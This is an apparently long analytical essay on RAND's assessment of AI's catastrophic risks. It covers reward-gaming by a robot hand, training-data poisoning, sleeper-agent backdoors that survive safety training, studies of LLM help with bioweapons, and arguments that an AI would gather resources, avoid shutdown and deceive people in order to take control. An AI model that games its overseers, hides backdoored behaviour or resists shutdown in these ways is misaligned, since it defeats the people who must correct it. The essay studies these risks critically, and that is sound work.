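Willis and colleagues divided the ways AI can contribute to a catastrophe into five factors, which they admitted overlap.

| Factor | Examples in the assessment | What the examples show |
|---|---|---|
| Enabling information: AI gives malicious people knowledge or tools they lacked | Researchers used drug-discovery software to design toxic molecules; a campaign in Argentina's 2023 presidential election made a fake video of the opposing candidate | People can turn useful software to harmful ends |
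| Specification failure: the system pursues a goal that does not capture what people wanted | A robot hand learned to hover between a camera and a ball, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball | A system can score well without doing its task |
| Robustness failure: the system malfunctions on inputs unlike those in its training | Facial-analysis software misclassified more than a third of darker-skinned women in the worst case, but under 1 percent of lighter-skinned men | Good average accuracy can hide a high error rate for some groups |
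| Adversarial attack: someone manipulates the system's data or inputs | Stickers on a stop sign prevented a self-driving car's vision system from recognizing it | Small changes that would not fool a person can fool a machine |
| Errors that are hard to detect and correct | A lawyer filed a court brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented | People may accept a fluent answer without checking it |

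The robot hand comes from a 2017 experiment by Paul Christiano and colleagues. They wanted the hand to grab a ball, but rewarded it whenever a human observer, watching through a camera, thought it had. Blocking the camera's view earned the same reward as grabbing the ball. Developers who try to make a system honest by punishing its lies face a similar problem, because people can only punish the lies they notice.

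RAND takes its facial-analysis figures from a 2018 paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. The figures are a poor guide to the error rates of current software, but the underlying problem is general. According to Willis and colleagues, lighter-skinned people made up more than 80 percent of the training data, so the software had fewer other faces to learn from. An AI system for detecting nuclear attacks would have a more extreme version of this problem, because its developers would have no recordings of a real nuclear missile attack to train it on. They would have to rely on tests and simulations, which might not resemble a real crisis.

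Attackers can corrupt an AI system by controlling a small share of its training data. RAND cited research in which malicious examples made up only 0.1 percent of the data, equivalent to 1,000 items in a set of a million. Developers who collect data from the open internet may struggle to notice so few.

The lawyer reportedly asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real and accepted its answer that they were. Others discovered the error because legal citations are easy to look up and a lawsuit leaves time to do it. A national leader who receives a missile warning may have only minutes to check it and no independent way to do so.

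All five factors are real, and researchers have demonstrated most of them repeatedly. But the harm in RAND's examples is small compared with a global catastrophe. Whether the same faults could contribute to one depends on what people connect AI systems to and whether anybody could intervene in time, and experiments on AI models alone cannot answer either question.

### Nuclear war

In the simplest nuclear scenario in the AI chapter, a government connects a badly designed AI system to its nuclear command and control, and the system causes an unintended detonation. Willis and colleagues considered this scenario the least likely. They thought people were much more likely to remain in charge but act on bad information, as in the false missile warning described earlier. Analysts call this inadvertent escalation. The false warning could come from a fault in the system or from an attacker tampering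 with it.

There is good evidence that people trust automated systems too much. Psychologists have studied this automation complacency in aviation, medicine and driving, and RAND's sources also include the British report on the loss of a Royal Air Force Tornado in 2003. An American Patriot missile battery shot down the aircraft after the battery's computer classified it as an enemy missile. The Patriot's crew had the authority to hold fire but little time to question the classification. The case shows that people also trust automation too much in war, although a decision to launch nuclear weapons would involve more people and presumably more caution.

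AI could also lead a government to start a nuclear war deliberately. Deterrence works because each side expects the other to have enough weapons left after an attack to retaliate. A government that believed its sensors and AI could locate all of its enemy's weapons might risk a first strike to destroy them. In RAND's scenario, the government overestimates its technology, so the danger exists even if the system doesn't work. A working system could also be dangerous, because the other side might fire early for fear of losing its weapons.

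Willis and colleagues also described several ways AI could affect nuclear risk from outside the command system. It might help intruders obtain the information they need to compromise nuclear command and control. Militaries might use it for deception, which could contribute to an arms race and make rivals trust each other even less.

The evidence for these scenarios is mostly strategic analysis. RAND cites books and reports, some of them published by RAND itself, in which deterrence specialists reason from what is known about past crises and how governments behave. This reasoning can establish that a sequence of events makes sense, but not how often it would happen. More recent work has the same limit. In *AI in military decision-making*, Garcia (2025) called the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications the most serious long-term risk of military AI. Garcia, a professor at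 Northeastern University, wrote for the Global Challenges Foundation, whose 2021 survey of global risks the Senate committee had relied on.

It is unclear whether AI would make nuclear war more or less likely. Willis and colleagues listed among AI's benefits that it could provide a check on human errors, and a system that correctly identified a false alarm might prevent a war. In their chapter on nuclear weapons, they wrote that war appeared to be getting more likely because of worse relations between nuclear powers and the possible spread of weapons to more countries, neither of which depends on AI. If crises became more frequent, analysts would find it hard to tell how much AI had contributed.

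### RAND's evidence on biological weapons

The AI chapter's discussion of pandemics relies on two experiments, and neither directly concerns pandemics. In the first, published in 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues altered the scoring of a generative drug-discovery model so that it rewarded toxicity. The model generated tens of thousands of possible chemical weapons in six hours. The experiment showed that such software is easy to redirect, but the researchers produced only designs, and one of them told a journalist that making the molecules would be another barrier. Toxic chemicals also do not spread from person to person, so the study supports a concern about pandemics only by analogy, on the assumption that similar software could design a contagious pathogen.

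There is now some evidence that AI can help design working viruses. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organization in California, said AI models had helped compose complete genomes. Sixteen of the designs became working bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. This goes further than a list of molecules on a computer, but expert laboratories did the work and the viruses do not infect people.

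RAND researchers ran the other experiment. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) tested whether LLMs helped people plan a biological attack. Willis and colleagues cited the study for two of the models' suggestions, a way to spread toxins and a cover story for acquiring what they called a pandemic agent. They did not report its main result, that the models made no significant difference. Calling the agent pandemic also seems to be wrong, because the example in the original study concerns the bacterium that produces botulinum toxin, and botulism is not contagious.

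Mouton and colleagues formed 12 teams of three people, most with relevant research experience, who played attackers in one of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, while the other two also had one of two LLMs available in summer 2023. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, with a limit of 80 hours per person. Eight experts then scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), four for its biology and four for its practical operation.

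The researchers combined the two scores into a measure of viability by multiplying them and taking the square root. When a plan is good in one respect and poor in the other, this gives a lower result than an ordinary average would. For instance, scores of 1 and 9 give 3 instead of 5.

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
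| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

On average, teams with an LLM scored 0.22 points lower than teams without one. The p-value was 0.64, so if the models had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 64 percent of the time. None of the 12 plans was good enough to be the basis for an effective attack. Some teams complained that their model refused to answer questions, and others complained that they had to spend time checking its answers.

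The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers estimated that they could have detected a difference of about one point, and that they would have needed ten times as many teams to detect one of 0.22. Differences between the teams mattered more than access to a model. Three extra teams took part, and one whose members were skilled at getting around LLM safeguards produced the highest-scoring plan, at 5.24, relying mainly on published scientific papers. Only four experts scored that plan, and they did not hold the group discussion that lowered the other scores by an average of more than half a point.

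Mouton and colleagues also noted that biological attacks are rare. A database covering 50 years of terrorism lists 209,706 attacks, of which 36 were biological, and the median number of deaths was zero. They gave this proportion as 0.0001 percent, but it is about 0.017 percent. Either way, the risk of small attacks without AI seems low, but the record provides little evidence about the risk of a single attack that could start a pandemic.

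Willis and colleagues omitted the null result, which came from the kind of controlled comparison their claim needed. The result would have weakened their case that AI already amplifies the risk of pandemics, but it would also have supported their view that the evidence for an AI catastrophe was inadequate. They acknowledged that knowledge is not enough to make a weapon, since an attacker also needs the physical means to apply that knowledge.

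### From written advice to laboratory work

Since RAND published the assessment, researchers have disagreed mainly about tacit knowledge, the practical skill gained through laboratory work. If tacit knowledge is essential, a beginner will fail even with perfect instructions from a chatbot. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argued that safety assessments rely too heavily on this barrier. Their paper, also from RAND, reached a very different conclusion from the 2024 experiment. They tested three models from 2024 and judged that all three gave accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. They also cited a Norwegian ultranationalist who had carried out the complicated chemistry needed to make an explosive.

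In the two RAND studies, Mouton and colleagues measured whether people with access to a model made better plans than people without it, while Brent and McKelvey examined whether the models' instructions were correct. Correct instructions are a reason for concern, but the same information may be available elsewhere, and no beginner had tried to follow the instructions. The earlier experiment used systems from 2023, and newer models would probably have done better.

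In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to work in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading mid-2025 LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody gave them protocols or told them which materials to use.

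The main measure was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with LLMs succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five people without them (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant, and nine successes were too few to measure the effect precisely. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with LLMs cutting beginners' chances by about three-quarters or more than doubling them.

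Other results were more favourable to the models. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7 percent of the LLM group and 62.5 percent of the internet group succeeded, a significant difference. The LLM group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After the trial, they combined the data from all the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

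LLMs helped least with assembling DNA, because they often recommended incorrect sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. These findings suggest that both a lack of practical skill and bad advice held participants back. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, came to the same conclusion after analysing participants' conversations with the models. Their reanalysis, a joint project of RAND and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. If wrong answers were why the 2025 study found no effect, a repeat of the study with newer models may find one.

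The distinction between advice and execution also explains an apparent conflict between the trial and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), which tested beginners on eight sets of biological problems that could be solved on a computer. Beginners with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also did better than experts using the internet on three of the four sets for which expert scores were available. Almost 90 percent of participants said they had little difficulty obtaining sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

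LLMs working alone often did better still. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's set of 322 questions about laboratory troubleshooting, experts averaged about 22 percent, beginners with LLMs averaged 28 percent, and recent models alone scored between 55 and 61 percent. The beginners apparently failed to elicit the models' best answers or replaced good answers with worse ones. More experienced users might benefit more. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) makes this point about people with basic university training in biology, who can ask better questions and judge the replies.

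A review by Sara Hooker of Cohere Labs and her co-authors found that studies of AI and biological risk were at an early stage and often speculative, and that the models then available did not seem to pose an immediate risk. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argued in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak protection. Both positions can be right if beginners usually fail but persistent ones sometimes succeed.

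Success in the laboratory trial would also not have given anyone a weapon. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and materials, which an attacker would need to acquire unnoticed. The attacker would then have to choose a dangerous pathogen, produce enough of it and release it effectively. But real attackers could take longer than eight weeks and get help from other people.

The total risk also depends on how many people attempt an attack. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, people who want to carry out an attack rarely have the expertise and resources to do it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries that AI will give them that expertise. If LLMs made each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed and led twice as many people to try, successful attacks would become 2.8 times as frequent. Laboratory trials measure only the change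 in each attempt's chance of success.

### Decisions by AI developers

AI companies have acted before experiments gave clear results. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons, according to the same Hindustan Times article. That December, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that major models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from fragments of DNA. The institute's findings concern what models can write, and the companies had not measured the effect they were guarding against.

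Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent test by a developer. Beginners had five hours to plan how to reconstruct the 1918 pandemic influenza virus in a laboratory. They used either an early version of Reflection's model Beam or Kimi K3, which was already available. The company concluded that neither model gave beginners material help, but the trial provides little support for this. It was very small, one participant's result was far from the others, and it was designed to compare the two models with each other. No group worked without a model, so the company could judge how much the models helped only from the quality of the plans. The participants did no laboratory work, and Reflection said its own laboratory trials were at an early stage.

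According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of research on general-purpose AI, much of the key evidence about malicious people and the technical obstacles they face is confidential, and testing is often illegal because these weapons are dangerous. RAND's assessment used only unclassified sources, so officials with access to secret material may have had better grounds for judging the risk than the AI chapter provides.

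### Environmental damage

Willis and colleagues saw environmental harm mainly as a specification failure. For example, a farming company might use AI to maximize its output, and the system might recommend clearing forest because its goal did not include the value of forests. A mining company might use AI to find new sites without considering the damage to the land. Companies already make decisions like these without AI because they do not pay the full cost of polluting or clearing land. Both examples are hypothetical, and the chapter does not measure how often AI leads to worse decisions than a manager would have made.

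The chapter cites research estimating that training one AI model produced about 600,000 pounds of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about 11,000 pounds a year. Training the model therefore produced about as much as 55 people do in a year. The estimate comes from a paper on language-processing systems, and a figure for one model is little help in estimating how much energy companies use to train and run AI as a whole. The chapter also mentions a warning that AI could eventually consume as much energy as a small country. That would add to climate change, but a small country produces only a small share of the world's emissions.

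RAND judges that AI is about as likely as people to cause a global environmental catastrophe. This could mean that AI is an additional source of danger with the same probability as the existing one, which would roughly double a small risk. It could also mean that AI systems would make the same kinds of mistakes as the people they replace, in which case AI would not amplify the risk. The rest of the passage compares AI with human decision-making, which suggests the second meaning.

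Willis and colleagues' view that this likelihood is already high is hard to reconcile with their findings on climate change. They considered warming of 2°C likely but not catastrophic on a global scale, and put the probability of warming above 4°C at less than 1 percent. Other environmental problems, such as groundwater loss, might account for the difference, but the chapter does not estimate their probability. Willis and colleagues also acknowledged that AI might reduce environmental damage by giving people better information.

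### Finance, infrastructure and cyberattacks

The best-documented loss in the chapter is from 2012, when Knight Capital Group, an American trading firm, lost $440 million in one day because its new high-speed trading software had a fault that nobody found before the firm started using it. The case shows how quickly an automated system can do damage, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because the chapter describes an ordinary software fault and gives no indication that the program had learned its behaviour from data. The loss was also limited to one company. It would take more than 20,000 losses of that size to reach $10 trillion, the economic threshold for a global catastrophe that RAND took from the United Nations paper.

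A wider financial crisis would require many firms to fail together. This could happen if they used the same AI model, or if their different systems reacted to one another's trades faster than people could intervene. Willis and colleagues raised the problem of speed but did not analyse how much financial firms' AI systems have in common.

For power stations, electric grids and water plants, the main concern was AI as a target. Operators have begun to use neural networks to detect cyberattacks on industrial equipment. An attacker who could corrupt a network's training data could teach it to ignore the attack. Operators may also use AI to forecast electricity demand. In another example, attackers send consumers fake discount offers to get them to use more power at times of peak demand, which could cause blackouts. The offers deceive people rather than machines, so attackers could do this whether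 or not the grid used AI.

RAND cites an analysis of the cyberattack that conventional hackers carried out on Ukraine's power grid. The analysis shows that such attacks are a real hazard, but not that AI makes them worse. The AI chapter contains little on how well an AI system could attack a network on its own, and it predates the 2026 incidents in which AI agents acted without authorization.

According to Willis and colleagues, whether disruption grows into a global catastrophe depends on how fragile and closely connected the affected systems are, rather than on revolutionary AI abilities. Studies of how a blackout spreads from one region to another, or of how long hospitals can operate without power, would therefore help researchers estimate the danger from AI, even if the studies did not involve AI. However, capable AI could matter a great deal if it let a small group attack many systems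 at once.

### Small increases in large risks

According to the chapter, AI amplifies catastrophic risks, but there is "inadequate evidence to suggest that the added dynamics would lead to global catastrophic risks" within the assessment's time frame. An illustrative calculation helps show how both statements can be true. If the chance of nuclear war is *p* every year, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one war in 30 years is 1 − (1 − *p*)³⁰.

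| Illustrative effect of AI | Yearly chance | Chance over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 1.00% | 26.0% |
| Raises the yearly chance by a hundredth | 1.01% | 26.3% |
| Raises it by a tenth | 1.10% | 28.2% |
| Lowers it by a tenth | 0.90% | 23.8% |

These numbers are illustrations rather than estimates, but they show that a modest amplifier can matter if the original risk is large. Raising the original risk by a tenth would add about 2.2 percentage points over 30 years, roughly 11 times the chance of a supereruption implied by RAND's figures. Even raising it by a hundredth would add slightly more than that chance. AI could therefore be an important cause of catastrophic risk without creating any new kind of disaster.

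Waiting to see whether a war happens could not confirm that AI had raised the yearly risk of war by a tenth. The probability of getting through 30 years without a war would be 74 percent with a yearly chance of 1 percent, and 72 percent with a yearly chance of 1.1 percent. A lack of direct evidence is therefore to be expected even if AI does raise the risk by this much, so it is not a reason to think that AI has no effect.

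RAND's statement about inadequate evidence may mean that nobody has shown AI will cause a catastrophe in the next few decades that would not otherwise happen. This is correct, and it is consistent with AI raising the probability of existing dangers. But readers could also take it to mean that AI's contribution to catastrophic risk is probably negligible. That would conflict with the chapter's summary table, which lists amplification of nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as one of the most significant consequences of AI, and with the sentence just before the statement, in which Willis and colleagues wrote that AI makes catastrophes more likely in some cases.

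The first reading is more plausible, but it doesn't indicate how much AI amplifies other risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) identifies part of the reason, which is that researchers have written few concrete, step-by-step accounts of how present AI systems could lead to catastrophe. With such an account, they could at least measure the early steps. For example, they could test how often military officers accept a false warning from a computer, much as Hong and colleagues measured how often beginners complete a laboratory task.

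RAND and the AI companies also used different standards. RAND looked for evidence that AI would lead to catastrophe and found too little. The companies tried to rule out that their models would help someone make a biological weapon, and in 2025 they found that they could not. The same incomplete evidence can support both conclusions. The companies' standard makes more sense for deciding on precautions when an error could kill millions of people and the precautions cost comparatively little. It is less suitable for predicting what will happen, because researchers can rule out few dangers that they have not studied thoroughly.

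## Scenarios in which people lose control to AI

Besides familiar disasters that AI could amplify, such as nuclear war and pandemics, RAND's AI chapter discusses what Willis and colleagues called global human disempowerment, in which AI systems take over and people can no longer control their own affairs. They wrote that no report on catastrophic AI risks would be complete without discussing this scenario. They gave it two paragraphs and concluded that such hypotheses were "thought exercises in philosophical AI circles, rather than empirical and evidence-based concerns".

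### The argument for a takeover

Willis and colleagues described the argument as a collection of worries about imagined futures. Its steps are roughly these:

1. AI systems become far more capable than people, either because developers build them that way or because the systems improve themselves beyond what anyone intended.
2. People may then lack the intelligence to notice, understand or resist what the systems do.
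3. A system this capable could have any goals, including goals that are harmful to people.
4. It could pursue those goals by drawing power and resources away from people.
5. It would be hard to control because of its superior intelligence, its different goals and its ability to act on its own.

Philosophers call the claim in step 3 the orthogonality thesis, and step 4 is an application of instrumental convergence. For example, a system whose only goal is to make as much of a product as possible needs electricity, materials and money, and it will make less if somebody switches it off. It therefore has a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, whatever the product is. The worry dates back to at least 1970. The chapter quotes Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who said in a magazine profile of an early robot that year that computers in control might decide to keep people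 as pets.

Most of these steps are only claims that something could happen. A system could have harmful goals, but its developers choose how to train it and will try to give it harmless ones. Evidence that they often fail makes the argument much stronger, and the chapter contains some. For example, the robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball had learned a goal its trainers did not intend.

The chapter also cites *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, for the claim that retraining an AI system can hide an error instead of correcting it. Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, and one form taught models to conceal it better. The researchers planted the fault deliberately,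 so they did not show that such faults arise by themselves, but their experiment bears directly on step 5. Willis and colleagues cite it elsewhere in the chapter but not in the passage on disempowerment, which makes the argument look more purely philosophical than it is.

### The verdicts for 100 years and 30 years

Willis and colleagues considered the likelihood of an AI takeover within 100 years unknowable, because nobody can predict how technology will develop or how people will use it. For the next 30 years, the period Congress had specified for estimates of cumulative risk, they found "no compelling evidence that such a scenario could occur".

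The reason they gave for the 100-year verdict also applies, to a lesser degree, to 30 years. The transformer, the network design behind LLMs, dates from 2017, seven years before the assessment, and a forecaster in 1994 could not have anticipated it. The chapter reports that some researchers expect AI progress to slow as developers run short of data and computing power or get less improvement from each increase in them, while others expect new methods to keep it going. Willis and colleagues did not say who was right, and the 30-year verdict depends partly on the answer.

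A footnote to that verdict cites two works, one of which is Mariana Lenharo's December 2023 news article for *Nature*, *AI consciousness*. It reports that a group of consciousness researchers said nobody knew whether AI systems are, or could become, conscious, and had asked the United Nations to support more research into the question. Whether AI is conscious has almost no bearing on a takeover. Consciousness means having experiences, and a system can be very good at achieving a goal without having any, as chess programs are. Even if a takeover required consciousness, an article reporting that scientists don't know whether machines can be conscious would not show that they can't.

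The other work is *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo. Other researchers had reported that some abilities seem to appear suddenly once a model reaches a certain size. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that these jumps often resulted from how researchers scored the models. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and a model gets credit only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of a fully correct answer is *p*¹⁰.

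| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

A model that improves steadily from one size to the next will therefore seem to make no progress for a long time and then improve abruptly. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored models' arithmetic answers to give partial credit, much of the abruptness disappeared.

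Schaeffer and colleagues' paper is relevant to one version of the takeover scenario, in which a model acquires a dangerous ability so suddenly that nobody has time to react. If abilities grow smoothly, developers have a better chance of seeing danger coming. But smooth growth can still be fast, and a model that improves steadily for 30 years could end up far more capable than people. Users also tend to care whether the whole answer is right. A model that completes a dangerous task 90 percent of the time is a threat in a way that a model with a 1 percent success rate is not, even if the underlying improvement was gradual. Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that AI would stop improving or remain controllable.

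### What a lack of evidence shows

Willis and colleagues wrote that nobody had produced compelling evidence that an AI takeover could happen within 30 years. They did not claim that a takeover in that period is impossible, and neither source supports that claim. Evidence that it is impossible might be a proven limit on what machines can do, or a method of control that demonstrably works on systems more capable than the people using it. The chapter offers no such evidence. A hurried reader could easily take what Willis and colleagues wrote to mean that there will be no takeover before the 2050s.

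A lack of evidence counts against a hypothesis if one would expect to have found some by now. Suppose that in 2024 someone thought there was a 10 percent chance of an AI takeover within 30 years. Suppose also that if a takeover were coming, there would be an 80 percent chance of seeing no clear evidence of it so early, and that if none were coming, there would certainly be no such evidence. Finding none should then lower the estimate only to about 8 percent. If the 80 percent figure were 20 percent instead, the estimate should fall to about 2 percent. Willis and colleagues did not discuss how much evidence they would have expected by 2024, so it is difficult to tell how reassuring its absence should be.

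RAND also objected that even if people lost control of a very capable AI system, it was "still unclear how actual catastrophic risk would occur", and asked what such a system would have to do for the result to count as a global catastrophe. But RAND's own method counted reduced human capability as a kind of consequence. By that standard, a permanent takeover would be a catastrophe in itself, even without further deaths or destruction. The objection is reasonable only as a question about how a takeover would lead to mass death, which is narrower than the question RAND set out to answer.

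### Slow disempowerment

Despite this sceptical verdict, the summary table at the start of the AI chapter lists the possible disempowerment of people among AI's most significant consequences, and the assessment's closing chapter repeats the entry. The verdict and the entry are compatible, because an unlikely outcome can still be very serious, and the table rates likelihood separately. Still, the entry is odd, given that the text describes disempowerment as a thought exercise.

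A better explanation may be that RAND used "disempowerment" in two senses. The passage on global human disempowerment is about a takeover by very capable machines. Elsewhere in the chapter, Willis and colleagues listed the "disempowerment of human decisionmaking" among slow-moving risks, alongside the disruption of government and the economy. Slow disempowerment does not require superintelligence. People could gradually hand decisions to software until they no longer understand how it makes those decisions and cannot easily take them back.

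The chapter gives real, small-scale examples of this. Courts and parole boards in the United States have used computer models to predict whether someone will commit another crime, and people have wrongly been denied parole as a result. Some models are too complicated or too secret for the person concerned to find out how they work or challenge the result. Employers use algorithms in a similar way. These cases are much better documented than any takeover, but they are far from a global catastrophe, and in many of them other people can still change the rules.

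Seven months before RAND published the assessment, Benjamin Boudreaux, a RAND researcher who co-wrote it, described a slow version of the danger in RAND's panel discussion *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024). He said he was worried about small harms that get worse over time, and compared AI to climate change as a possible "slow-moving catastrophe" that weakens institutions and people's ability to direct their own lives. The Debrief reported the panel alongside the work of the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who distinguishes a sudden AI catastrophe from an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until it can no longer recover from a shock.

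The other panellists disagreed about what to fear most. Nidhi Kalra, who shared responsibility for AI in the assessment, said she was less worried about AI than about climate change, nuclear war and rising inequality. Her main concern about AI was that people would no longer be able to tell fact from fiction. Edward Geist, another of the assessment's authors, called AI a potential "amplifier for human stupidity". Jonathan Welburn thought the worst case was that owners of capital would end up with all the wealth and make all the decisions, in which case most people would lose control of their affairs to other people rather than to AI.

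The slow version avoids several of RAND's objections to a takeover, since it relies on existing technology and on well-documented habits such as automation complacency. Its weakness is that it has no obvious end point. People have given up control to bureaucracies, markets and earlier machines without disaster, and have often been better off. Showing that AI is different would require evidence that people cannot reverse the process once they want to.

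### Extinction and present harms

By the time RAND published the assessment, the possibility of human extinction from AI was widely discussed outside philosophy. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* describes two public statements from 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest experiments. One of its questions was whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization". Two months later, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war.

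The extinction statement is evidence that many specialists took the danger seriously, and Willis and colleagues mentioned it in their section on how AI risk might change over the next decade. But the statement gives no mechanism, probability or date, so someone who feared an engineered pandemic could have signed it as easily as someone who feared a takeover.

*Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress*, published in *Science* in 2024, five months before RAND's assessment, warned more specifically that companies were building systems that can act and pursue goals on their own, and that this could lead to an irreversible loss of human control. An earlier version by Russell, Kahneman and colleagues (2023) lists a RAND affiliation for one author, Jan Brauner, and includes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, so the group is hard to describe as a philosophical circle. RAND had better grounds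 for writing that the concern was not yet empirical, because the *Science* article argued mostly from trends and the weakness of existing safeguards. A study commissioned by the US government and published in March 2024 was much more alarming. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move 'Decisively' to Avert 'Extinction-Level' Threat From AI*, it warned that AI could, in the worst case, threaten the survival of the human species.

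Other researchers thought talk of extinction was itself harmful, and Willis and colleagues quoted some of these critics in an early chapter of the assessment. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay for the magazine *Noema*, Lajoie, Sridhar and other researchers argued that worrying about a rogue superintelligence could distract regulators, scientists and the public from more pressing problems, such as mass surveillance, disinformation and manipulation, military misuse of AI, and an economic system unprepared for AI. They thought dealing with these problems would also help prevent a catastrophe later.

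This objection assumes that attention is limited and that concern about extinction diverts some of it from present harms. It does not depend on whether a takeover is possible. The assumption is plausible for a newspaper's front page or a legislator's week, but less obviously true of regulation. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes both loss of control and harmful manipulation among its four systemic risks. So at least one set of regulators has considered both concerns.

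The remedies overlap too. Independent testing, incident reporting and the power to withdraw a faulty system would help with both a biased parole model and a system that ignores its instructions. The two sides conflict when one wants something the other considers wasteful or dangerous. Someone who fears extinction may support a halt to the development of advanced AI, while someone concerned with surveillance may see little benefit in a halt that leaves existing systems in use. Because RAND's method describes consequences without ranking them, Willis and colleagues could report this dispute without taking a side.

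### RAND's extinction study

In 2025 RAND researchers returned to the question of what a hostile AI system could do. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist, wrote *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* with Emily Lathrop, an engineer, and Alvin Moon, a mathematician, both of whom had also worked on the assessment. Vermeer described the project in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American.

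The team tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. The researchers defined extinction as the death of every human being, not the collapse of civilization. They assumed that an AI system was trying to kill everyone and asked whether it could succeed using nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* describes the work as simulations, but Vermeer's account describes an analysis of physical and biological limits.

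| Method | Could it kill everyone? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Probably not | The world's 12,000 or so warheads could not reach everybody, irradiate all usable farmland or produce as much ash as the impact that killed the dinosaurs |
| Pathogens | Plausibly | A combination of pathogens could probably be almost completely lethal, but isolated communities would be hard to reach |
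| Carbon dioxide and ordinary climate change | No | People could move to places that remained habitable, such as the poles |
| Much stronger greenhouse gases | Yes, in principle | A few hundred million tonnes would be enough, if nobody noticed and stopped the production |

Human extinction is difficult to cause because a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the species. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of the world's eight billion people would still leave about 800,000 alive. To leave fewer than 5,000, a disaster would have to kill more than 99.9999 percent.

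Vermeer and colleagues concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI system would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing, and keep going after society had begun to collapse. They thought that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident, but that someone could plausibly build an AI system that could do all four, perhaps without intending to.

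The original hypothesis may not hold, since the team described two ways in which an AI system might kill everyone, and Vermeer wrote that it is "not absurd" to think one could. The answer depends largely on the word "conclusively", because almost nothing about a future technology is conclusive. Vermeer advised continuing to develop AI, because people value its benefits, while reducing the means of destruction through fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance. He also supported research on AI safety.

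The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on extinction risk, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It mainly argued that RAND had tested the wrong step, because conquerors rarely need to kill a whole population. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01 percent of the country's nine million inhabitants. An AI system that took control through a similar show of strength, or by deceiving or hiring people, could later cause extinction by any method and over any length of time. The organization also argued that the study had no reason to limit a very intelligent system to three methods its human authors had thought of.

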